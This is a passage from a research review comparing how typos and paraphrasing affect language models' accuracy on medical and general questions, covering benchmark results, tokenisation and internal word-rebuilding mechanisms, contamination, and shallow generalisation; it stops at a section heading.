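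Two features of the test may exaggerate the difference. The researchers put the answer options into lay language too, as Kostić and colleagues did with synonyms, which can remove the technical term that a model would recognise. The typos were also sparse, since one to four errors in a MedQA patient story affect about 1% to 3% of the words. In Kodavali and Singh's tests, typos in 10% of the words lowered MMLU scores by 1.6 points, so MedGuard's typos might lower scores by half a point or less, which is too small a drop to detect with 100 questions.

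The third test, conducted in Chinese, appears in *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers altered patients' opening questions and sorted the chatbots' new answers into those that kept their meaning, those that changed but were medically sound, and those that changed and contained a medical error.

| Chatbot | Same meaning after rewording | Same meaning after spelling errors | Medical error after rewording | Medical error after spelling errors |
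|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Doctor PuJiang | 15% | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Rewording looks worse than misspelling on every measure, but the difference could be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of 5 for rewording and multiples of 10 for misspelling, which suggests that they come from as few as 20 reworded and 10 misspelled answers. If so, ChatGPT made four medical errors after rewording and none after misspelling. If both changes were equally risky, all four errors would still fall among the reworded questions about 18% of the time.

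Another result suggests that much of the change had nothing to do with the edits. Punctuation errors changed the meaning of every answer from ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot. A misplaced comma is unlikely to matter more than a full rewording, so the chatbots' answers would probably have varied even without edits. Repeated runs of the original questions would have shown by how much. Grammatical errors, which resemble both rewording and misspelling in some ways, led to medical errors in 30% of ChatGPT's answers and 10% of Doctor PuJiang's.

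Differences in the amount of misspelling explain much of the disagreement among the five studies. Bolton and colleagues and the MedGuard team scattered a few typos through long texts and found little effect. Kumar and colleagues misspelled up to every word and found a large effect. Roy Choudhury and colleagues added only one typo, but always in a clinical term, and it reduced performance more than renaming a term did. A few random typos probably harm performance less than a thorough rewording into lay language, and heavy misspelling probably harms it more than a fluent paraphrase.

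### Typos, sound-alikes and missing words

Other studies tested misspelling without rewording. Joshi and colleagues tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT on health-related text. The GPT model and Llama judged the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease and answered questions about medical notes. BlueBERT, an older medical model that classifies text but doesn't write it, did only the first two tasks.

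The researchers added typos at nominal rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the words with homophones, and deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. They called a result stable if performance fell by less than 5% of its original level and catastrophic if it fell by more than half. The table counts each combination of model, task and rate once.

| Change | Improved | Stable | Worse | Catastrophic |
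|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Joshi and colleagues' main finding is that performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 conditions (56%). That count overstates the amount of evidence because it includes several measures of the same answers, such as accuracy and F1. The table has only 72 combinations, and performance held steady or improved in 40 of them, also 56%. Within those 72, the share was 63% for typos, 71% for homophones and 33% for deleted words. The share for deleted words was significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

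The typos were harsher than those in most studies. The program targeted nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and altered 20% to 50% of the letters in each chosen word, so "diabetes" could have two to four wrong letters. It is impressive that the models coped so often, but "stable" is a generous label, because a model with 80% accuracy could lose almost 4 points and still qualify. In Brittlebench, the comparison by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing caused a smaller drop than that for every model except GPT-5.

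Deleting words removes information, so it counts as neither paraphrasing nor misspelling. But all four catastrophic results followed deleted words, which suggests that missing content is more dangerous than misspelled content. A paraphrase that drops a detail may do the same kind of harm.

### Everyday and expert wording

The most recent test of lay vocabulary found a small effect. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, replaced medical terms with everyday equivalents from a published vocabulary. They used 100 questions each from MedQA, a set of tweets about vaccines, and PubMedQA, the set of questions about biomedical papers that Bolton and colleagues used.

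Averaged over the three sets, everyday wording lowered the accuracy of three small open models by 1.8 points but did not lower GPT-4.1-nano's. The losses were larger on MedQA, where Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each lost 4 points and Qwen2.5 7B lost 2, while GPT-4.1-nano gained 1. Each set has 100 questions, so one point is one question, and the uncertainty ranges before and after rewording largely overlap. Adding a false health claim to the prompt lowered accuracy much more, by 7.2 points on average, even though the claim was labeled as unsupported.

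The small average is in line with the result on AMEGA, the set of clinical cases on which models lost 2.5% of the marks when synonyms were used. But swapping listed terms is a mild form of rewording, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. Alkaeed and colleagues, whose paraphrases also changed whole sentences, found everyday language among the most disruptive of their ten kinds of rewording.

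Everyday wording is not always the harder kind for models. In *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations* (Rahman and Lybarger, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote 350 questions from Reddit in eight styles: four reading levels from elementary to graduate school, plus formal, informal, expert and lay. Ten open models answered all the versions, and GPT-4o scored their answers against an expert's answer to the original question.

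Models gave worse answers to the rewritten questions, especially in correctness and completeness. The drops were particularly large for the graduate-level and expert versions. These put ordinary people's questions in expert terms, whereas in MedGuard models did worse on exam questions put in lay terms. Perhaps models do best when a question is worded the way that kind of question usually is.

A simpler explanation is that rewriting lost information. In Rahman and Lybarger's example, rewriting a 364-word question at elementary level cut it to 96 words and changed a left foot "severed and re-attached" after a car accident to a foot that was hurt. Health-informatics annotators rated how well a separate sample of 120 rewritten questions kept the original meaning, but this example left out a detail that could matter to the answer.

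Alkaeed's single-author study, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), deserves less weight. It compared word substitutions with changes to sentence structure on samples of 100 MedMCQA questions. Substitutions lowered the share of valid responses by an average of about 3 points, and changes to structure lowered it by about 5. This would reverse the finding by Kostić and colleagues that synonyms do more harm.

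But the procedure for changing sentence structure also replaced medical terms with related ones and made the restructuring optional, so both conditions changed the vocabulary. One supposed synonym for "auscultation" (listening to the body) was "stethoscope" (the instrument). The models were also old, and two of the five, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are designed to encode text, not to write answers, so it is unclear how they produced the formatted explanations that the test scored. The results may show that changing a question changes the output, but they are poor evidence about which kind of change matters more in current models.

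### Clinical terms and ordinary words

A typo in a clinical term should do more harm than one in an ordinary word. Readers can usually guess a misspelled "three" or "since" from the rest of the sentence, but if a drug name is misspelled, the rest of the sentence may not show which drug was meant.

Kumar and colleagues' results support this. One misspelled medical term made the search step miss the right page 6 points more often, compared with 4 to 7 points for letter errors spread through the whole question. It also increased GPT-4o-mini's refusals, but by half as much as those letter errors did. When GPT-4o-mini did answer, it stayed closer to its original answers than with any other change. A misspelled term seems to have misled this chatbot less often than it stopped it from answering.

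The trial-table system has no such safeguard when a typo makes it drop one condition from a question. Roy Choudhury and colleagues note that a dropped condition changes which trials the query returns without warning. If a user asks for lung cancer trials of one drug and the system fails to recognise the drug, it may return a table that looks correct but lists the wrong trials.

Joshi and colleagues looked directly at the share of altered words that were medical terms. With 10% of the text altered, the models' answers tended to get worse as that share rose. At higher rates of alteration there was no visible pattern, possibly because once half of the words are damaged, the surrounding text no longer helps the model recover even the ordinary ones.

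Misspelling a clinical term occasionally improved the score. One abstract in the study describes gallbladder cancer, which the answer key classifies as a digestive disease. The model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour), which is medically reasonable but was counted as wrong. When typos obscured "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model chose the digestive category and was counted as correct. A gain in accuracy after misspelling is therefore not necessarily a sign of robustness, since here it came from the model having less information.

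Rewording a clinical term can cause similar trouble. Zhao and Yang tested a MedQA question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, with everyday terms in place of "prothrombin time" and "platelets". Llama and Mistral switched from the right answer to a wrong one, while Qwen and GPT-4.1-nano did not. The researchers suggest the new terms made it harder to connect the laboratory tests in the question with those in the answer options.

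Clinical terms are also more likely to contain errors. Kumar and colleagues collected 1,026 recordings of health workers asking questions in Hindi and transcribed them with speech-recognition software. Errors were more common in specialist terms. "Colostrum", the first breast milk, became "chlorostem", and "asphyxia" became "X physia". Refusals rose by 4 to 8 points. A program that misspells words at random won't reproduce this tendency, so it may understate the harm of each real error.

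The evidence that clinical terms matter more is consistent but indirect. The cleanest test would compare two copies of the same question, one with a single typo in a clinical term and the other with a single typo in an ordinary word, and none of these studies did that.

### Grading students' answers

In a test from education, whether typos or rewording did more harm depended on the kind of rewording. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions, using a reference answer and a marking guide. They altered the students' answers, not the questions. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on agreement with human graders or slightly improved it. Typos lowered agreement, and synonym swaps lowered it most.

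This order matches the general benchmarks, where GPT-4o's fluent paraphrases lowered scores only a little and word-by-word synonym swaps lowered them much more. The reason may also be the same. Deng and colleagues found that some synonym swaps had changed the meaning of a student's answer or broken its grammar. A grader may be correct to mark such an answer wrong, even though the original deserved full marks.

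### The results side by side

The studies use different measures, so the sizes of the drops can be compared only within a row. A negative drop is a gain, and a blank cell means the study did not measure that change.

| Study | Task | Models | Drop from rewording | Drop from typos | Costlier change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Health-worker chatbot: rise in refusals | GPT-4o-mini and four small open models | 1 to 8 points | 13 to 18 points | Typos |
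| Kumar and colleagues | Same chatbot: quality of the answers given | Same five | 0 to 5 points | 0 to 4 points | Neither consistently |
| Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Queries to a table of cancer trials | Qwen3.8-27B | −1.3 to 0 points (renamed terms) | 5.9 points (clinical terms) | Typos |
| Bolton and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions about biomedical papers | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 0.1 to 2.5 F1 points | 0 to 0.5 F1 points | Rewording |
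| Yang and colleagues (MedGuard) | MedQA exam questions | GPT-4 | Significant | Not significant | Rewording |
| Xu and colleagues | Chinese patient questions: answers that changed meaning | ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot, Doctor PuJiang | 85% to 90% of answers | 20% to 80% of answers | Rewording |
| Joshi and colleagues | Tweets, medical abstracts and notes | GPT, Llama, BlueBERT | | More than 5% of the original score in 9 of 24 conditions | |
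| Zhao and Yang | Exam questions, biomedical papers and vaccine tweets | GPT-4.1-nano and three small open models | 0 to 2.7 points | | |
| Rahman and Lybarger | Health questions from Reddit | Ten open models | Significant, mainly in correctness and completeness | | |
| Alkaeed | MedMCQA: valid responses | GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT, BioBERT | 2.4 to 5.8 points | | |
| Deng and colleagues | Grading of science answers | Qwen2.5 72B | About none from paraphrases, largest from synonyms | Between the two | Typos against paraphrases, rewording against synonyms |

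## What happens inside a model when a question is misspelled or reworded?

When a question is misspelled, a language model has to work out what the misspelled word means. A reworded question has no such errors, but the model has to retrieve the same medical knowledge from different words. Researchers have studied how models process misspelled words in some detail, but they know much less about what paraphrasing changes inside a model.

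### How a typo changes the tokens

A tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, works from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the two pieces that most often occur side by side in a large body of text. A typo usually produces a string that isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces.

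Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is a single token, while the misspelling "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. "Hypertenson", in the misspelled lisinopril question, would probably be split in a similar way, although the exact pieces depend on the tokeniser.

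A tokenizer may split a drug name such as "lisinopril" into several pieces even when it is spelled correctly. A typo might then change only one or two of those pieces, a smaller change than it would make to a common word. But the remaining pieces may not identify the drug, because enalapril, captopril and others share its ending.

### How models put words back together

A model passes tokens through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B, a small model that several of these studies use). In each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then transform each token's hidden state separately.

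Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 7B rebuilds words from their pieces. They took words that are normally single tokens, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". In each layer, they checked whether the hidden state of the last piece was closer to the original word than to anything else in the vocabulary. In the best layer, about halfway through the model, this was true for more than 80% of words. When they added a typo instead, the figure was about 40%.

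Typos therefore do more damage than splitting alone, presumably because the pieces no longer spell the word. The test is strict, though, because a hidden state could carry most of a word's meaning and still not match it exactly. Even so, 66% of the misspelled words matched in at least one layer.

A model starts rebuilding a word from its pieces very early. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process by copying internal values from one run of a model into another. The model received "poor" as "po" and "or" in one run, and "error" as "err" and "or" in the other. When they copied a single attention output in the model's second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the final hidden state came to resemble "poor" instead of "error". Attention in that layer passes information about the first piece to the last, and neurons then combine the two.

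All 12 models tested showed the same two steps. Words split into more pieces took more layers to complete, but even words split into six pieces were mostly complete within the first fifth of Llama 2 7B's layers.

Where a word is split matters, as well as how many tokens it is split into. The model rebuilt "advanced" well from "ad" and "vanced" but badly from "advance" and "d", even though "advance" is a complete word with almost the same meaning. Its predictions after the "d" included "raft" and "iet" (as in "draft" and "diet"), which suggests that it had processed the "d" as the start of a new word. A typo that adds only one token can therefore do more harm than one that adds several.

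### Does rebuilding the word affect the answer?

When a question is split into single characters, models appear to rebuild the words internally and use them to answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* by removing the rebuilt words from the models' hidden states. Removing them in early layers substantially reduced accuracy, while removing them only in later layers had little effect, probably because the model had already used them. Blocking attention between characters of the same word in early layers also reduced rebuilding and accuracy.

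The share of words a model rebuilds is a poor guide to how well it will answer. Qwen2.5 7B rebuilt only about half of the original tokens and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy, depending on the test. Llama 3.2 3B rebuilt 56% to 71% and lost 31 to 36 points. Llama rebuilt most of its words in later layers, which may have been too late to help.

Splitting the same text into different tokens, without changing any letters, also shows how much harm unfamiliar tokens do by themselves. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this on 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*. The table shows their results on MMLU.

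| Model | Original accuracy | Drop with random splits | Drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5% | 16.3 | 29.1 |

Accuracy fell more with finer splits and less in the stronger models. Random splits lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by more than the 7.1 points it lost in Kodavali and Singh's test, where half the words had typos. Unfamiliar tokens could therefore account for much of the harm that typos do to this model, although the random splits probably affected more of the text.

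Models also seem to process altered splits much as they process misspellings. Zheng and colleagues gave models correctly spelled text split into single characters. Before instruction training, the models continued the text with misspelled words like "haviin" and "hoome". Instruction training largely removed this problem. It taught the models to answer fluently whatever the question looked like, which may also help them with real typos.

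### Altered splits compared with typos

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared altered token splits with typos. They measured how far each moved the hidden state at the end of a programming problem, using versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its training. As training went on, the shifts from both shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where they grew. The growth is hard to interpret because the last layer's hidden state is only a rescaled version of the one before. Tolerance of typos thus seems to develop gradually during training, even though nobody trains the model specifically for it.

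They then gave the finished model many altered versions of each problem and recorded how often at least one led to a working program. Misspelled versions succeeded more often than versions with altered splits. The typos were mild, however, so this result doesn't show that misspelling is harmless apart from its effect on tokens. Each typo either doubled a letter or replaced it with its neighbour on the keyboard, and Kodavali and Singh found doubled letters among the less harmful errors. The typos appeared only in the written description of the problem, not in the code, and they added fewer tokens than the altered splits.

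### Are there neurons for typos?

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons and attention heads that respond to typos. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"), then inserted stray letters or digits into the most important words of the definitions. To separate the effect of typos from the effect of extra tokens, they also tested correctly spelled definitions split into the same number of tokens. They called the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to misspelling "typo neurons" and tested the models with these neurons switched off.

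| Model | Neurons switched off | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100% | 86% |
| | Random | 98% | 87% |
| | Typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100% | 95% |
| | Random | 98% | 94% |
| | Typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

(The accuracy of 100% is by design, since they kept only definitions that each model could already answer.)

Switching off the typo neurons lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 13 points on misspelled definitions, but by 16 points on correctly spelled ones. The neurons are therefore useful, but they don't form a separate spelling corrector. They probably help process word forms in general, with misspelled words needing more of that processing. The method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted.

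The evidence for special attention heads is weaker. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off the "typo heads".

A typo can change a model's hidden states even when the model repairs it and answers correctly. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, found that typos in Korean exam questions shifted hidden states in much the same direction whether or not the model answered correctly. This direction differed from the one that separated right from wrong answers on clean questions, so wrong answers to misspelled questions differed internally from ordinary wrong answers, at least in the four models they studied. A simple classifier could detect kinds of typo it had not seen in training, with average scores of 0.91 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance.

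### When repair fails

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words and measured how closely the final hidden state resembled that of the original word. The match was almost perfect when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but similarity fell to about 0.5 out of 1 when all of them were. In the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the hidden states of heavily scrambled words became less like those of the originals in the later layers.

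The effects of typos in several words also add up. In the definition test, accuracy fell as Tsuji and colleagues added more typos, though it fell less in larger models.

People use the rest of a sentence to work out a misspelled word, but models seem to rely on it much less. When Wei and colleagues replaced all the surrounding words with blanks, the models rebuilt the scrambled word about as well as before. Kaplan and colleagues found that models rebuilt split words only slightly less often without context. Tsuji and colleagues argue from less direct evidence that context matters more. They found many typo neurons in the middle layers, which combine information from the whole text.

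The scrambled words all had at least ten letters, with the first and last left in place, so each usually matched only one real word. Context should matter more for short words and for typos that produce another real word, such as "dysphasia" for "dysphagia".

A longer question can also give the model enough clues to answer correctly even if it can't work out the misspelled word. If a typo makes "lisinopril" unrecognisable in the question about the man with a cough, his hypertension and dry cough still suggest an ACE inhibitor. A question that asks only which class lisinopril belongs to gives no such clues. This is a good reason to expect more failures on short questions, but none of these studies compared short and long questions directly.

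**Rare words and drug names.** Kaplan and colleagues also tested words that the tokeniser always splits into pieces. They inserted the hidden state of the last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6% of these words, no layer's hidden state produced the right word, even though the spelling was correct. If this is also true of some drug names, the model may have no complete word to recover when a user misspells them.

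This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on drug names. Busigin and Pinter left out rare words and technical terms because their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison. The best evidence that typos in clinical terms are especially harmful still comes from models' answers.

### What changes when every word is intact

A model doesn't have to work out the intended word in a paraphrase, as it does with a misspelling. "Heart attack" is as easy to read as "myocardial infarction", but the model may have learned a fact mostly from texts that use one of the terms. Whether it can use that fact to answer a question that uses the other depends on how closely the two terms are connected inside the model.

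A model's hidden states usually differ between true and false statements, so a small classifier, called a probe, can learn to tell them apart. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference persists when a statement looks different but means the same thing. They added typos or stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have").

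The researchers trained new probes on each altered set, so a lower score meant that true and false statements had become harder to separate inside the model, not just that an old probe had failed on new text. They also measured each set's perplexity, or how hard its text was to predict. In a model with public training data, statements with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data, so perplexity is a reasonable measure of unfamiliar wording.

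On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with scores of at least 0.96. Scores fell as perplexity rose, across four datasets and most of the ten models. The signal weakened about as fast for MMLU questions the model had answered correctly as for the full set, so a correct answer to the original question did not indicate a more robust signal. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.1 70B declined fastest with one type of probe, but larger models did slightly better when the researchers asked them directly whether each statement was true.

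Typos, punctuation changes and Yoda-style word order all weakened the signal roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. The Yoda-style sentences are spelled correctly, so misspellings can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar text, whether misspelled or reordered, seems to make the model's knowledge harder to access.

Translation did not fit this pattern, because it weakened the signal more than the other changes did without measurably raising perplexity. So a fluent text can still weaken the signal if all its words have changed. But translation is a far larger change than a paraphrase, and the machine translations may have contained mistakes.

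Haller and colleagues measured a signal inside the model, which could weaken without changing the answer. They did not test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to generate unusual wording automatically while preserving the meaning. Their results therefore don't show that a patient's everyday wording weakens the signal.

### What this predicts for the paraphrase–typo gap

These mechanisms suggest how the gap, which is positive when rewording costs more, should change:

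| If this increases | The gap should become | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words with typos | More negative | Yes. Accuracy generally falls as the typo rate rises. |
| Number of pieces per misspelled word | More negative | Only with altered splits of correctly spelled text, by Zheng and colleagues. |
| Rarity of the misspelled words | More negative | Not directly. Tests on clinical terms point this way. |
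| Strength of the model | Less negative | Partly. In Brittlebench, it was about −4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and −7 to −11 for the open models. |
| Amount of rewording | More positive | Partly. In *Compared to What?*, flip rates rose as paraphrases changed more tokens. |
| Unfamiliarity of the new wording | More positive | Only for Yoda's word order, and only inside the model. |

The last row could help explain why word-by-word synonym swaps hurt performance so much more than GPT-4o's fluent rewordings did. The swaps probably raised perplexity more, but this is a guess because neither Kostić and colleagues nor Romanou and colleagues reported the perplexity of their paraphrases.

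Perplexity might also provide a common scale for comparing typos with paraphrases, which existing comparisons lack. Researchers could choose misspelled and reworded versions of each question that raise perplexity by the same amount, then compare accuracy. If unfamiliar text is the main cause of both losses, accuracy should fall by about the same amount for each. If paraphrases still reduce accuracy more, as the translation result suggests they might, something other than unfamiliar text would have to explain the difference.

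## Does failing on reworded questions show shallow generalisation?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The reworded question has the same meaning and the same correct answer.
2. A model that had learned the content would answer both versions alike.
3. The model answers the original correctly and the reworded version wrongly.
4. Typos of comparable severity do less harm, so the model isn't simply fragile.

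If all four premises hold, dependence on familiar wording looks like the best explanation. The argument can still fail if a premise is false or if another explanation fits the same results.

### How well the premises hold

Support for premise 1, that rewording leaves a question's meaning unchanged, depends on how well a study checked this. Some of the studies most often cited for the conclusion used a weak check.

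Premise 2 treats knowledge as all or nothing. A medical student who is 55% sure of an answer may give a different one when the question is reworded, and nobody would conclude that the student had memorised a string of text. The premise is convincing only for questions that the model answers confidently. It also needs a human comparison, because a rewording that leads doctors to make mistakes has made the question harder. In MedGuard, doctors and senior students did better than the models on exam questions in lay language, which supports the premise there. MIT CSAIL's *The MedPerturb Dataset* makes a larger comparison, between four models' answers to 2,400 treatment questions and three human readings of each question. However, its 800 vignettes vary the patient's gender, which is not a form of paraphrase, as well as style and viewpoint.

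Changed answers alone don't establish premise 3. If a model gives two answers to a question similar probabilities, small changes in wording can switch its choice. Across many such questions, the original wording has no advantage, so paraphrasing should correct about as many answers as it spoils. If the model relies on the original wording, paraphrasing should spoil more answers than it corrects, and accuracy should fall. An accuracy drop is therefore better evidence of shallow generalisation than a high flip rate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer across paraphrases, but that alone doesn't show that models depend on the published wording. The pathology models whose answers changed with no detectable loss of accuracy look more like the first case.

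Premise 4 is the weakest. In Brittlebench, typos lowered every model's score more than paraphrases did, although the typos were very heavy. Where typos do less harm, this may be because models have seen many misspellings in training, in which case coping with typos also depends on familiarity. Haller and colleagues found that typos and odd word order weakened models' internal signal of truth by similar amounts when they made the text equally unfamiliar. A larger drop on paraphrases than on typos would therefore be ambiguous, and a larger drop on typos would not rule out shallow generalisation.

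### Paraphrased science questions

Navarro Carranza offers the most direct support for the argument. The study gave two small models about 600 ARC questions, half from the easy set and half from the harder one, then asked them again in paraphrase. Each model answered paraphrases written by the other, so neither was tested on its own style of writing. The answer options stayed the same, which avoids the problem in the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues.

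| Model | Question set | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

Rewording turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, which is necessary for the failures to show shallow generalisation. A drop of 6 percentage points on 300 questions is a net loss of about 18, which is significant by McNemar's test if no more than 84 questions switched between right and wrong, as seems very likely. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised test questions or near copies of them.

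The study didn't check the training data for such copies, and it did little to check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Software accepted a paraphrase if it wasn't empty, differed from the original and was at least 60% as long. Navarro Carranza then read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added or dropped information. If a model can only guess among the four options when a paraphrase is faulty, faults in about 9% of the paraphrases would explain Qwen's whole 6-point drop on the easy set, and faults in 17% would explain Mistral's 10-point drop. Those are high rates, but a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases. In Brittlebench, which also includes ARC, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and the open models lost far less accuracy.

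The study had no typo condition, so it doesn't address premise 4 at all.

### A model trained on one style of note

The clearest case of dependence on wording comes from *RetiJev* (2026), in which Liu, Wang and colleagues trained small models to choose among fixed answers about eye disease. For questions about grading a disease, a program generated each case as a list of findings, such as the number of haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, and worked out the correct grade from published criteria. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then wrote up the findings as a clinical note.

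The researchers checked each note by having a language model list its findings in a separate run. They kept the note only if the list matched the original exactly. This tests meaning better than most checks do, because it covers the facts on which the answer depends.

A pilot covering three grading systems compared two versions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model. One was trained on notes in a standard style, and the other on the same notes plus one paraphrase of each. The pilot tested both on new cases, alongside two larger models that had no training on these notes: Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, and Jev 1.13, a commercial decision-making model.

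| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained on standard notes and paraphrases | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 99.9% | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| Paraphrased | 83.0% | 99.5% | 84.7% | 93.1% |
| Paraphrased by a different language model | 78.1% | 97.4% | 83.3% | 92.0% |

The model trained only on standard notes lost 17 to 22 points when the writing changed but the findings did not. The other model was the same size and was trained on the same cases, so the lack of varied wording in training almost certainly caused the drop. This is shallow generalisation in the sense used here. But the two larger models lost at most 4 points on the same notes. The pilot shows that narrow training can produce shallow generalisation, but gives no reason to think broadly trained models have it to the same degree.

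Adding paraphrases to the training data nearly eliminated the drop in performance. It is less clear whether this taught the model to read clinical notes or only gave it a wider range of notes to recognise.

Memorised answers can't explain the improvement, since every test case was new. The model also did well on notes written by a language model whose output wasn't in its training data. But the test used only grading systems that were in the training data, and the language model that wrote the new notes probably followed the same paraphrasing instructions. A later result also suggests that training helps little with rules it doesn't cover. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the same answer to paraphrases of a case, its accuracy on decisions that depended on rules absent from training rose only from 79.7% to 80.3%.

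Training on reworded questions can raise a model's score on one test without much improvement on related tests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test built from short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on that half and on the problems left out of training. Its accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test, stayed at 28% to 30%.

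Their term "shallow generalization" refers to this pattern, in which gains extend to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. By that definition, a model could pass every paraphrase test and still generalise shallowly. But the evidence is mixed. Guessing scores about 24% on TrueDetective, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. In programming, training on rewritten problems from one benchmark also raised the score on another benchmark from 55% to 67%.

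If a clinic only needs the grading systems the model was trained on, exposing the model to more of the ways doctors write may be enough to fix the problem. To test whether the model had learned more than those systems, the researchers could put the criteria of an unfamiliar one in the prompt and ask the model to apply them.

### Contamination

If a model had memorised test questions word for word, paraphrasing them would lower its score. Two studies looked for signs of this and found few.

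*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested models on sentences from their training data and on newer sentences they could not have seen. The models' answers were about as consistent across paraphrases for the new sentences as for the old ones. This is evidence against memorisation, but all but one of the models were so inconsistent that a difference would have been hard to detect.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models and rarely found that a model did well on the original wording but badly on the paraphrases. They take this as a sign of little contamination.

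Steady performance under paraphrase only rules out contamination with near-exact copies. If the training data also contains reworded copies, the model may do well on every version, and paraphrasing won't reveal the contamination. Such copies are common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's training data and found at least one equivalent problem for every question in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the copies they found. Contamination can therefore cause a drop in scores under paraphrase or hide one, depending on whether the copies are near-exact or reworded.

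### Questions the model barely knew

A model assigns a probability to each answer option, and the margin is the difference between the top two. If the margin is small, almost any change can reverse the order of those two options. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, right answers to the French questions turned wrong most often among the quarter with the smallest margins.

Answers also change more often at small margins when the wording stays the same. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) changed only the order of the answer options. A very small model gave different answers in 72% of comparisons when its margin was smallest and in none when its margin was largest. According to the paper, this relation is partly true by definition, since a small margin means that a small shift will change the answer. The finding still shows that the failures are concentrated where the model was least certain.

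Answers about medical images also tend to flip more often when the model is uncertain. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) used entropy, which is highest when a model divides its probability evenly between yes and no, to predict which answers about chest X-rays would flip when the question was reworded. The prediction scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Setting aside the 20% of questions with the highest entropy cut the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7% and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%.

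Weak knowledge doesn't explain every flip, because a model can also reverse an answer it strongly favoured. One chest X-ray model, MedGemma-4B, favoured "yes" by odds of about 6,000 to 1 when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung). Asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it slightly favoured "no". *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* gives this case as an example chosen for its large shift, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

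### Does robustness simply follow accuracy?

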